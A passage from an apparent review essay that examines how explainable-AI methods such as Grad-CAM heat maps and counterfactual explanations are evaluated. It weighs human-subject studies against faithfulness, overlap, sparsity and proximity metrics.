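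*GastroViT* (2025), a paper on classifying images of the digestive tract, claims that visualisations "help physicians by increasing trust in AI judgements". As evidence, it reports that two XAI methods, Grad-CAM and SHAP, highlight the same area in example images. The first step of this argument is weak, because two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. Nauta and colleagues therefore classify agreement between methods as a measure of coherence, or fit with what people already believe, and not of correctness. More trust might not help physicians either. The same part of the paper shows SHAP maps for images that the model misclassified, and a physician who trusted the model more in those cases would be worse off.

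*A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with Explainable AI for Lung Cancer Classification* (2025) asserts that Grad-CAM and SHAP "build clinician trust by enabling clinicians to understand and validate AI-driven diagnoses". This follows a description of how Grad-CAM computes gradients, averages them into weights, combines the weighted layers and lays the result over the scan. The paper's conclusions about understanding, trust and clinical adoption rest on the software's ability to produce a heat map, not even on a score.

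Researchers in the same field can ask clinicians instead. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, investigated how satisfied health professionals were with the model's interpretability and how much they trusted it. Stated trust is evidence about clinicians, though it is a modest outcome.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

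Published counts of human testing differ widely. The oldest and smallest comes from *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), which examined a workshop's reading list.

| Source | Papers counted | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 research papers from a 2017 workshop's reading list | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduced an XAI method at 12 leading conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
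| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 XAI papers from three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in the Scopus database | 0.7% |

The 0.7% figure is the most striking and the least secure. Suh and colleagues began with all 18,254 papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They narrowed these to 253 by searching for terms that suggested human testing, discarded 16 as off topic, and read the remaining 237. Of those, 128 had tested explanations with people and 109 had not.

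The weak point is the step from 18,254 papers to 253. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" to come just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so an abstract would not have qualified just by reporting "a user study with 40 participants" or describing 35 neurosurgeons making diagnoses with and without a heat map. The final percentage counts the other 18,001 papers as untested, although nobody read them for human studies, so the 128 papers are a minimum.

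Suh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but the error could be larger. If 11% of the 18,254 papers tested explanations with people, the share Moshkovitz and colleagues found at machine learning conferences, there would be about 2,000 such papers and the search would have found one in 16. Checking a random sample of a few hundred unread papers would show whether the search missed that many.

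The denominator is also a problem because it includes every paper that matched the first search, whether or not the paper made any claim about people. Some will have used an XAI method to study a physical process, or claimed only that an explanation was faithful. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that research aimed at scientific discovery may not need human evaluation, though they expect it to be a small minority. They also label the 253 papers as having "claims about humans", although the search detected only vocabulary about human testing. A paper can claim that doctors will trust its heat maps without using any of those words, and such papers are the most likely to overreach.

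They also misread the earlier survey by Miller and colleagues, writing that none of the 23 papers it examined included any empirical testing. The survey's detailed results show human data in four of the 17 papers on topic and in one of the five off topic. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, which leaves four out of 14. The misreading is understandable, because Miller and colleagues sum up their results by saying that researchers were not undertaking serious behavioural experiments. In any case, a list of 23 suggested readings cannot represent a field, and Miller and colleagues call their survey merely illustrative.

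Nauta and colleagues give firmer figures, though for an earlier period. They sorted papers by the type of evaluation described in the main text. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% used some quantitative measure, and 22% reported a user study. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved domain experts. Purely anecdotal evaluation became less common over the years, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%, so the improvement came mostly from computational evaluation. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, so they may have missed some human studies, and their sample came from leading conferences, whose papers may differ from the rest of the literature.

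The figure of 11% is more recent but rougher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). The error rate of about 12% is as large as the share of papers they report as having user studies, and 25 answers are too few to show how accurate the model was on that question. They also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, 56% of the same papers claimed to test faithfulness, and the gap between the two figures suggests that human testing has not become routine in machine learning.

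None of these surveys measured overreach directly, which would require counting how many of the papers that make a human-centred claim lack a human test. Moshkovitz and colleagues come closest, reporting that 76% of the papers in their sample demonstrated or discussed a concrete downstream impact of explainability. Even if that 76% includes every paper with a user study, at least 65% of all the papers discussed such an impact without one. Some of those impacts, such as correcting a model automatically, would not involve a person's understanding, so the proportion that overreached could be considerably lower.

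Applied fields may do worse than the leading conferences. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Of these, 63 included an explanation method and 22 measured faithfulness. Only four of the 22 reported user-study evidence that explanations improved clinicians' decisions or helped them trust the model to the right degree. The count of four excludes any study that tested clinicians and found no improvement, so it too may understate how often researchers involved clinicians.

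### The case for testing without people

A paper without a human study is not necessarily a failure. Miller and colleagues complain that AI researchers build explanations for themselves, but they explicitly do not ask for a behavioural experiment in every paper. They regard proxy studies as valid, especially early in a method's development. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods presented as useful to stakeholders, not research on the internal workings of models for its own sake.

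One reason to evaluate explanations without people is that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations. People could not judge that many, and a developer choosing among them needs a test that runs overnight. Nauta and colleagues collect several further arguments. Many user studies depend on crowdworkers, whom critics describe as poorly paid and weakly protected. The results of user studies are also hard to replicate or compare, and a study done too early can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea or lend support to a poor one. Finally, people tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method that accurately reveals a model's odd reasoning may be rated below one that hides it. This last argument, like a similar one in *RISE*, supports leaving people out only when testing faithfulness.

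On this basis, Sokol and Vogt propose testing each part of an XAI system, such as the algorithm that computes the attributions or the display that presents them, by the means that suit it. Algorithms would mostly get computational tests, while displays and ways of communicating would be tested with people. If a user study of the whole system fails, researchers may not know whether the attributions were wrong or the colours were confusing, but they could find out by testing the parts separately.

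On this view, a paper that claims only faithfulness needs to test only faithfulness. *Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) reports deletion and insertion scores for heat maps of tissue images. Its new model has a deletion area of 0.57, against 0.68 for the weakest alternative, and an insertion area of 0.52, against 0.41. The authors conclude that the highlighted regions are "more decision-critical", which is a statement about the model. A critic could object that areas from different models are not directly comparable, but further computation could settle that dispute.

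Sokol and Vogt extend the defence to counterfactual explanations, where it is harder to accept. They suggest that counterfactual methods need only computational tests of correctness and domain-specific requirements, because people have already thoroughly tested this type of explanation. The reasoning resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that human experiments should come first, but whether it holds depends on which claim those experiments supported. Miller and colleagues summarise research in psychology and philosophy which holds that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They also cite findings that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. This research is a good reason to offer a rejected applicant a counterfactual, and some reason to keep it short. It does not establish that applicants understand the bank's model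 better when the counterfactual changes two features instead of four, which a researcher assumes when treating a sparsity score as a measure of understanding.

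## Faithfulness scores tested against human performance

Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations give people a better understanding of a model. They varied how correct the explanations were, kept everything else the same, and measured how well 200 participants predicted the model's outputs. Earlier researchers had either compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones or looked for correlations between metrics and human performance.

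### An experiment that sets correctness directly

Each participant saw a jagged curve with a heat map over it and predicted whether an AI would label the curve Class A or Class B, a task called forward simulation. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's label after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

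Baer and colleagues generated each curve of 200 time points as a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance. At a random position they added a feature 30 points long, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The random walk has peaks and valleys of a similar size, so nobody could tell from the curve alone which one was the feature. A correct heat map marked the feature's 30 points. This did not reveal the class, because the feature's position was unrelated to it. Participants still had to look at the marked part of the curve and work out what a peak or a valley there meant.

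The researchers made an explanation less correct by moving the marked region sideways. In the 85% condition, 85% of the region still covered the feature and the other 15% covered an adjacent stretch of random walk. The colours, smoothness and amount of noise in the heat maps stayed the same. Each participant saw heat maps at only one of four levels: 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Before the added noise, these levels correspond to intersection-over-union scores of 1, 0.74, 0.54 and 0.38.

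Baer and colleagues used a simulated AI that gave each curve the label matching its added peak or valley, so they knew the right explanation in every case. With a trained network, they could only have estimated whether an explanation was correct. Photographs would also have given them less control, because people can recognise a dog or a bird without help and may predict the model well despite a poor heat map.

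| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

The researchers decided in advance that a difference of 0.10 in accuracy, or two more errors in 20 predictions, would be large enough to matter. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Mean accuracy was 0.066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017, so the true effect could be zero or a loss of more than two predictions in 20. Accuracy at 70% was significantly lower than at either 100% or 85%. The researchers found no significant drop from 70% to 55% and could rule out one as large as 0.10.

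Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. The means also fit a simpler explanation: accuracy may have declined steadily until it had almost no room left to fall. It dropped by similar amounts from 100% to 85% (0.066) and from 85% to 70% (0.081), which left it only 0.044 above chance. A further drop of 0.10 would have put it below chance.

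The averages hide a split between participants. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody predicted more than 15. Lower correctness thus reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

People who predicted the AI's labels well could not always say what it was doing. Only 14 of the 51 people in the fully correct condition named the right pattern, localised peaks and valleys, when asked what the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 labels correctly, 12 named it, nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned to associate a shape under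 the heat map with a label without understanding the rule. Across all four conditions, 23 people described only the heat map, not the curve, so they may not have known how to use the explanation.

Participants also rated five statements, including one that they understood how the AI worked. Their ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the fully correct condition, with coefficients from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other conditions most correlations were close to zero, and Baer and colleagues attribute the few exceptions to chance. At 70% correctness, two in five participants agreed that they understood the AI, although the group predicted its labels barely better than chance. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that asking people whether they understand is least informative when the explanation is wrong.

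The experiment had no group without an explanation, so the near-chance accuracy at 70% and 55% could mean that the heat maps did not help, or that they drew attention away from the right part of the curve. Three earlier experiments that Baer and colleagues review suggest that wrong explanations can do harm. Participants worked with AI support on bird photographs, architectural styles or logic puzzles, and did worse when the explanations were wrong. However, the researchers measured how well people did the task with the AI, so the wrong explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they understood it.

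### Overlap scores and judgements about images

The older evidence mostly comes from heat maps produced by existing XAI methods. Researchers could not control how correct these maps were, so they looked at whether people did better with the ones that scored well.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an early test with human participants that did not use a metric. The researchers trained models for which they knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more, then showed heat maps to 50 online workers. The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

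In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared metrics with the accuracy of people working with an AI. They asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a classifier had labelled an image correctly. About half judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, made by either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's output. Others saw three similar images from the training data.

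The researchers scored each heat map by how well it matched a box that a person had drawn around the object. They used three metrics: the pointing game, intersection over union, and a pass-or-fail version of intersection over union with a threshold of 0.5. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. The highest would account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Extremal Perturbation, and for both methods on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

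These numbers are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they may seem. People drew the boxes, so the scores measure plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations only for images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". The correlations therefore show whether well-placed heat maps led people to accept correct labels, but not whether the maps helped them catch mistakes.

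In the same study, one group saw heat maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in an image without using the classifier, so the maps could be faithful to the classifier only by coincidence. Yet over all the ImageNet trials, which included images altered to fool the classifier, this group was right 72.1% of the time, against 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no heat map. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people with any of the three kinds of heat map did about six to eight percentage points better than the classifier alone. People who saw the image, the label and the confidence score without a heat map did about four points better. Some of the remaining gain may have come simply from having the object pointed out.

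Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations, and applied it in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the main task, participants saw one image with four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and chose the prediction they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names to keep participants from relying on what they already knew, and many of the images showed bird species that most people cannot tell apart. With Grad-CAM, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had not, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

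In another task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that it was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct bird predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between this confidence and how well the Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object. The overlap scores had no meaningful relationship with participants' choices in the main task either.

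*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking participants for fine-grained ratings, which can differ greatly from person to person. The criticism concerns explanations that compare parts of an image with stored examples, but it could also apply to the confidence ratings for Grad-CAM. It applies less to the main task, in which participants only had to choose one of four options.

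When Kim and colleagues revealed the class names in some of the ImageNet tests, accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that people who know which object to look for may favour the heat map that fits it most closely, whether or not the prediction it explains is correct. If so, a close fit, which overlap scores measure, may sometimes lead people to the wrong answer.

### Deletion scores and predicting the model

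Comparing a faithfulness metric with forward simulation bears more directly on the assumption at issue. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants and six feature attribution methods. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They did this three times, with different images each time. The researchers withheld the explanations during the tests because participants could otherwise have read the answer off a heat map without learning anything about the model. Baer and colleagues, however, describe the participants as predicting from the explanations.

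The researchers used three scenarios. In the first, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that most people cannot tell apart. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to anticipate its mistakes. Separate groups trained without explanations or with a control heat map that did not depend on the model.

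Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by dividing participants' accuracy after training with explanations by the accuracy of those who trained without them, and averaging over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the explanations helped. Grad-CAM scored highest on huskies and wolves, at 1.34. By the last round, people who had trained with it predicted 84.1% of the outputs, against 62.9% for those without explanations. The control heat map scored 0.95. The best methods scored 1.13 on leaves, and no method scored above 1.00 on foxes.

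The most useful method changed with the task. Saliency, which marks the pixels the output is most sensitive to, was one of the two least useful methods for the biased model, scoring 1.06, but tied for first on leaves. A benchmark that gives methods a single ranking for all purposes could not have predicted both results.

The researchers compared usefulness with the deletion score. They found a weak relationship, perhaps a negative one, since some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves were among the most faithful by this metric. They say a negative relationship would be alarming because developers use such scores to decide which methods to pursue.

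The data are too limited to show whether the relationship is negative. Each scenario provides only six points, one for each method, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. Pooling the scenarios gives 18 points but mixes deletion scores from different models and images. The methods also produce maps that differ in sparsity, complexity and general appearance, and any of these could affect learning. As Baer and colleagues note, a researcher who compares whole methods cannot attribute a difference in human performance to faithfulness alone.

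Colin and colleagues' explanation for the fox result is that a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the model's decision but not which features of those parts mattered. If it marks the ears of both a kit fox and a red fox, a participant still does not know whether the model used their shape, size or colour. Using a computed measure of visual similarity, the researchers found that explanations were less useful when the regions they marked looked more alike in the two classes. All six methods marked very similar regions on the two kinds of fox. People who saw fully correct heat maps in the experiment by Baer and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because they knew where to look but had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered.

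*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposed ranking heat-map methods by how much they help people predict what a model will do, and comparing that ranking with the metrics' rankings. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison for Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. LIME highlights whole segments of an image, while Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. The 166 participants, all technology graduates, each saw one kind of map. For each of 12 image classes, they looked at three examples and estimated the percentage of images in that class that the model would classify correctly. They also judged which of six further images it would get right.

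| Type of heat map | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong judgements about single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.127 | 0.901 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.069 | 0.850 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 0.128 | 0.874 | 21.3 points | 40% |

The three kinds of evidence gave different results. Participants' ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, including deletion, but people estimated the model's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and LIME had nearly the same deletion score, yet people's estimates were about three points closer with Grad-CAM. One possible reason, unrelated to faithfulness, is that the Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME showed it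 only faintly and Guided Backpropagation not at all. Kares and colleagues acknowledge this and displayed the original photograph above every map to reduce the effect.

They also examined whether people made better estimates for classes where a given kind of map scored better. For Guided Backpropagation, a deletion score that was worse by 0.1 went with estimates about 4.3 points further from the truth. LIME showed a similar but smaller effect, and Grad-CAM showed none. However, better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME, as did better scores on a related metric, monotonicity, for Guided Backpropagation. Of the nine combinations of faithfulness metric and map type, two showed significantly better estimates with better scores, as is usually assumed, two showed significantly worse estimates, and five showed no significant relationship.

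Both the favourable and unfavourable results need caution because they rest on only 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. Suppose people tend to guess that the model is 75% accurate whatever they see. Their estimates will be close for classes on which its accuracy is about 75% and poor for the rest. If deletion scores also happen to be better for those classes, the metric will appear to predict understanding even though people learned nothing from the heat maps.

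Kares and colleagues also measured the share of a heat map's intensity that falls inside the box around the object. Higher shares correlated with better human estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, and they suggest that such scores might be the most useful substitute for human results. Kim and colleagues tested the same kind of score for Grad-CAM and found no useful relationship, but their participants judged individual predictions rather than a model's accuracy on a whole class.

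### What a weak correlation can mean

A weak correlation between faithfulness scores and human performance can have several causes, so the correlational studies do not prove that faithfulness doesn't help people, though they are often cited together as proof. The metric may fail to measure faithfulness. People may have solved the task by eye, without needing the explanation. The explanations may have differed too little for any effect to show. Or faithfulness may be necessary for understanding but not sufficient. The table shows which of these causes each study design can rule out.

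| Study | Bad metric | Solved by eye | Too little difference | Necessary but not sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Open | Open, but less likely for dogs | Unlikely | Open |
| Kim and colleagues | Open | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open |
| Colin and colleagues | Open | Excluded where explanations helped | Open | Open |
| Kares and colleagues | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Baer and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Supported |

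None of the four correlational designs can rule out the possibility that the metric itself was bad. Two used overlap with boxes drawn by people, and the other two used deletion, which has its own technical weaknesses. In the comparison by Kares and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation scored better on deletion and Grad-CAM scored better on insertion, so at least one of these metrics is a poor guide to overall faithfulness. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by building the correct explanation themselves and then displacing it by a known amount.

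Participants may well have solved the ImageNet task from the photographs alone. Many of the people Nguyen and colleagues tested judged labels correctly even when the heat map barely touched the object, presumably because they recognized the object. This is less likely for dog breeds, which are unfamiliar to most people, and the correlations there were no stronger. Colin and colleagues controlled for this in their husky scenario, where the model got half the images wrong, so a participant who simply named the animal would predict the model's answers no better than chance. People who had trained with the better explanations also outperformed those who had trained without any, so they must have learned something from them. Kares and colleagues had no group without heat maps, so they cannot tell how much of participants' performance came from the photographs.

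Small differences in scores are mainly a problem for researchers who compare whole methods. Nguyen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compared individual heat maps, which vary much more, since one may fall on the object and another miss it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, a gap of 15 percentage points in correctness gave an inconclusive result, even with about 50 people in each group and tight control over everything else. They consider gaps of that size plausible between real methods. A researcher who compares three or six methods without that control could easily miss a real effect.

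Noise in the human data can also weaken a correlation. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, about 160 people judged 30 images each, and their answers were spread over 450 images and five conditions. That works out at roughly two answers for each image in each condition. A single image's accuracy would then usually be 0, 50 or 100%, which is a very rough measure of how well its heat map worked. As a standard approximation, the correlation a researcher observes is

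true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human measure)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not noise. If the metric were perfectly reliable and a quarter of the variation in human accuracy were genuine, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.22. The true relationship could thus be about twice as strong as the reported one, though that would still be moderate.

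If faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient, understanding should be poor when explanations are unfaithful and vary widely when they are faithful. Baer and colleagues found this pattern: nobody did well at 70% correctness or below, while at 100% some people did very well and others learned almost nothing. Among methods that are all reasonably faithful, other factors would then determine which ones help, so faithfulness would correlate only weakly with understanding. The fox scenario also fits this account, since its maps were about as faithful as those in the other scenarios but did not help.

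Explanations need to be faithful only when people depend on them. Someone who can recognise a lorikeet can judge whether the label "lorikeet" is right without a faithful heat map. It is also unclear how faithful an explanation has to be, because some people still predicted the AI very well when explanations were 85% correct.

Baer and colleagues varied overlap with a known feature rather than a commonly used metric such as the deletion score. Nobody has established how much overlap a deletion score of 0.57 or 0.68 would correspond to, so a developer who improves a deletion score may be moving from 70% to 85% correctness, from 85% to 100%, or not at all. The participants also learned a simple rule from one kind of heat map, and success at such a task may not carry over to real decisions. Researchers have begun to test prediction with other kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate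 Equally* (2026), for example, examines whether feature attributions put into words, or a language model's own written reasons, help predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs.

Faithfulness can matter to users' understanding, but a higher faithfulness score does not by itself show better understanding. Displacing a heat map clearly impaired people's predictions when they had nothing else to base them on. But more than half of the people with fully correct heat maps made fewer than 16 correct predictions out of 20, and in the studies of real methods, a better score often came with no improvement in human performance.

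## Counterfactual and simplicity scores tested against human judgement

Researchers still use sparsity and proximity scores because they expect people to understand small changes more easily. *CEL* (2026), a library for comparing counterfactual methods, describes sparsity as "encouraging simpler explanations". Liedeker and colleagues tested this expectation by comparing people's ratings of counterfactuals with the scores.

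### Seven metrics and five ratings

Liedeker and colleagues recruited 167 people online to rate 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, on mushrooms, heart disease and obesity. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals on average, so every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants rated five qualities, including how understandable and plausible the explanation was, whether it gave enough detail and how satisfied they were with it. The researchers also averaged the five ratings into a combined quality score.

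They compared these ratings with seven technical metrics: sparsity, proximity, distance to the nearest training examples, and four less familiar ones. Diversity measures how independent the changed features are of one another. Completeness measures how much of the combined importance of the model's top five features comes from those the counterfactual changes. The oracle score multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained models assign to the desired output, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The trust score does not involve anyone's trust and is the counterfactual's distance from the nearest examples of any other class divided by its distance from the nearest examples of its new class. If a counterfactual loan applicant is at a distance of 3 from the nearest rejected applicants and 2 from the nearest accepted ones, the trust score is 1.5.

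Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with combined quality (r = 0.307), and it would account for about 9% of the variation. The correlations for the other six metrics were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

Those near-zero figures are partly due to pooling datasets with different patterns. On the mushroom data, sparsity, proximity, diversity and distance to the training examples correlated negatively with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and combined quality (−0.38 to −0.64). On the obesity data, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively with several ratings, including satisfaction and combined quality (0.37 to 0.52). No correlation was significant on the heart data. Diversity went with lower ratings in one dataset and higher ratings in another, and such opposite relationships can cancel out in pooled data. A developer who used the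 mushroom results to choose a metric for a new dataset could easily choose the wrong one.

It is also unclear whether a higher rating in the analysis means a better or a worse opinion of the explanation. On the answer scale printed in the paper, 1 is the most favourable answer. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if they reversed the answers before the analysis. They describe averaging the ratings but don't mention reversing them. The mean ratings were about 2.1 for combined quality and 1.87 for understandability, which would be favourable on the printed scale but unfavourable on a reversed one. If they did not reverse the answers, people preferred mushroom counterfactuals with more changes, and a better trust score went with a worse opinion of the explanation. Reversing the answers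 would not change the sizes of the correlations, so the finding that most metrics predict ratings poorly holds either way.

### Combining the metrics

Researchers often report several metrics together, on the assumption that they jointly capture what a single one misses. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven metrics, 127 in all. They used five types of statistical model, from linear regression to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained each model on four-fifths of the explanations, tested it on the rest, and rotated the parts so that every explanation served as a test case. They measured success by

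R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. Linear regression averaged −1.25, which means its squared error was more than twice that of guessing the mean. Random forests did best but averaged −0.47 over all datasets and ratings. In the most detailed example, predicting satisfaction on the heart data, random forests averaged 0.07 over the 127 combinations of metrics. The best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

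Liedeker and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot reliably replace human evaluation, even in combination. But strongly negative scores are mainly a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. A model that learned that the metrics were irrelevant would predict the mean and score about 0. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset and up to seven metrics, a model could overfit even if the metrics did contain useful information. The score of 0.33, by contrast, is probably partly luck, since it is the best of 127 attempts on so few explanations.

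The same small numbers limit the separate correlations. Within one dataset, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.36 to 0.40 in either direction to be significant. Liedeker and colleagues argue that they had enough data to detect large effects, and that a metric with a correlation below 0.30 would be of little practical use. But a moderately useful metric, with a true correlation of 0.4, would reach significance only a little more than half the time. Comparing seven metrics with six ratings also risks false positives, because it produces 42 correlations per dataset, of which about two would be significant by chance. All the counterfactuals came from a single method, and if they differed little in sparsity or proximity, that would have weakened the correlations too.

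Even a strong correlation would have shown only that the scores matched people's opinions of the explanations, not their understanding of the model, because participants never had to predict an output or use a counterfactual for a task. A single underlying factor also accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings, so participants may have been reporting one general impression five times. The understandability rating is therefore a poor measure of understanding specifically.

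General impressions may still be predictable from qualities that people rate themselves. For the dataset behind *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on satisfaction and seven other qualities, such as feasibility and complexity. Liedeker and colleagues cite this work as evidence that human-rated qualities can model satisfaction, but argue that the relationship does not carry over to computed metrics. A person rating complexity can consider what a counterfactual's changes mean, while a sparsity score is only a count of them.

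### Which counterfactuals people choose

People's choices agree with sparsity and proximity somewhat more often than the ratings might suggest. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 online workers chose between counterfactuals. The one they preferred was also the best by proximity in 63.81% of cases and by sparsity in 69.51%. The researchers treat these figures as evidence that the metrics fail, but that depends on how many options people had. If they had two, guessing would agree with each metric half the time, so both metrics did better than chance. With more options, the same figures would be even further above chance. Twenty people are too few to establish that sparsity is the better guide.

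The disagreements may arise because people find some changes harder than others. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of advising a loan applicant with a high school diploma to get a master's degree, which may be a small change on a scale of education levels but would take years. In a second study, 41 people considered credit applications described by income, credit score, employment, education and loan amount. Choudhury and colleagues estimated how difficult each person found it to change each feature, and used these estimates to weight the distances. Together with a rule about which changes a person would accept at all, the weighted distance predicted 84.37% of choices. This is better than the pilot result, but it comes from a different study, and calculating the score requires information from each user that ordinary proximity does not.

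Choudhury and colleagues also summarise two experiments by Warren, Byrne and Keane with more than 330 participants, in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions more than causal explanations or no explanation. People found explanations easier to understand when all the changes were to categorical features, such as employment status, than when some were to numerical ones. Sparsity counts both kinds of change equally, so two counterfactuals with the same score can differ in how easy they are to understand.

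### Learning from close counterfactuals

People might still learn more from a counterfactual they do not prefer. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested learning with a game about feeding a group of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model made the group grow or shrink. Under a hidden rule, the second plant helped only when combined with one or two leaves of the fourth, or at least four of the fifth. After every second round, participants saw counterfactuals showing which choices would have given a better result.

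One group received the closest counterfactuals, which changed participants' own choices as little as possible. The other received what Kuhl and colleagues call computationally plausible counterfactuals, which had to match an example in the model's training data. "Plausible" is a technical term here and does not mean that anyone found the explanations reasonable. The researchers expected the second group to learn more because its examples were typical of the data.

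They found the opposite. Among the 74 of 100 recruits who passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with more aliens. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (p = 0.017), but the difference averaged over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.112). Kuhl and colleagues report significant differences in rounds 11 and 12, but only the one in round 12 is well supported. The paper appears to print the two test statistics in the wrong order, and the p-value of 0.012 for round 11 is not corrected for comparing 12 rounds. The corrected value would be about 0.14. The number of aliens is also an imperfect measure of learning, because each round multiplies the previous total, so a good early choice still raises the final total.

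The group with the closest counterfactuals was no better at identifying which plants were relevant. They classified an average of 2.9 of the five plants correctly, compared with 3.2 in the other group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The two groups also rated the explanations almost equally helpful (3.70 and 3.64). Researchers who had used only a questionnaire would have concluded that the choice of counterfactual made no difference.

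This evidence supports proximity, but for a particular outcome and setting. Kuhl and colleagues compared two ways of generating counterfactuals and did not test whether a given improvement in a proximity score leads to more learning. Their participants also knew nothing about alien diets, so no suggestion could seem unrealistic to them. A loan applicant knows enough about jobs, debts and degrees to notice an unrealistic suggestion. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tominaga and others in which people gave poor ratings to counterfactuals optimised for proximity and sparsity, and described them as unrealistic or undesirable.

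### An early warning from topic models

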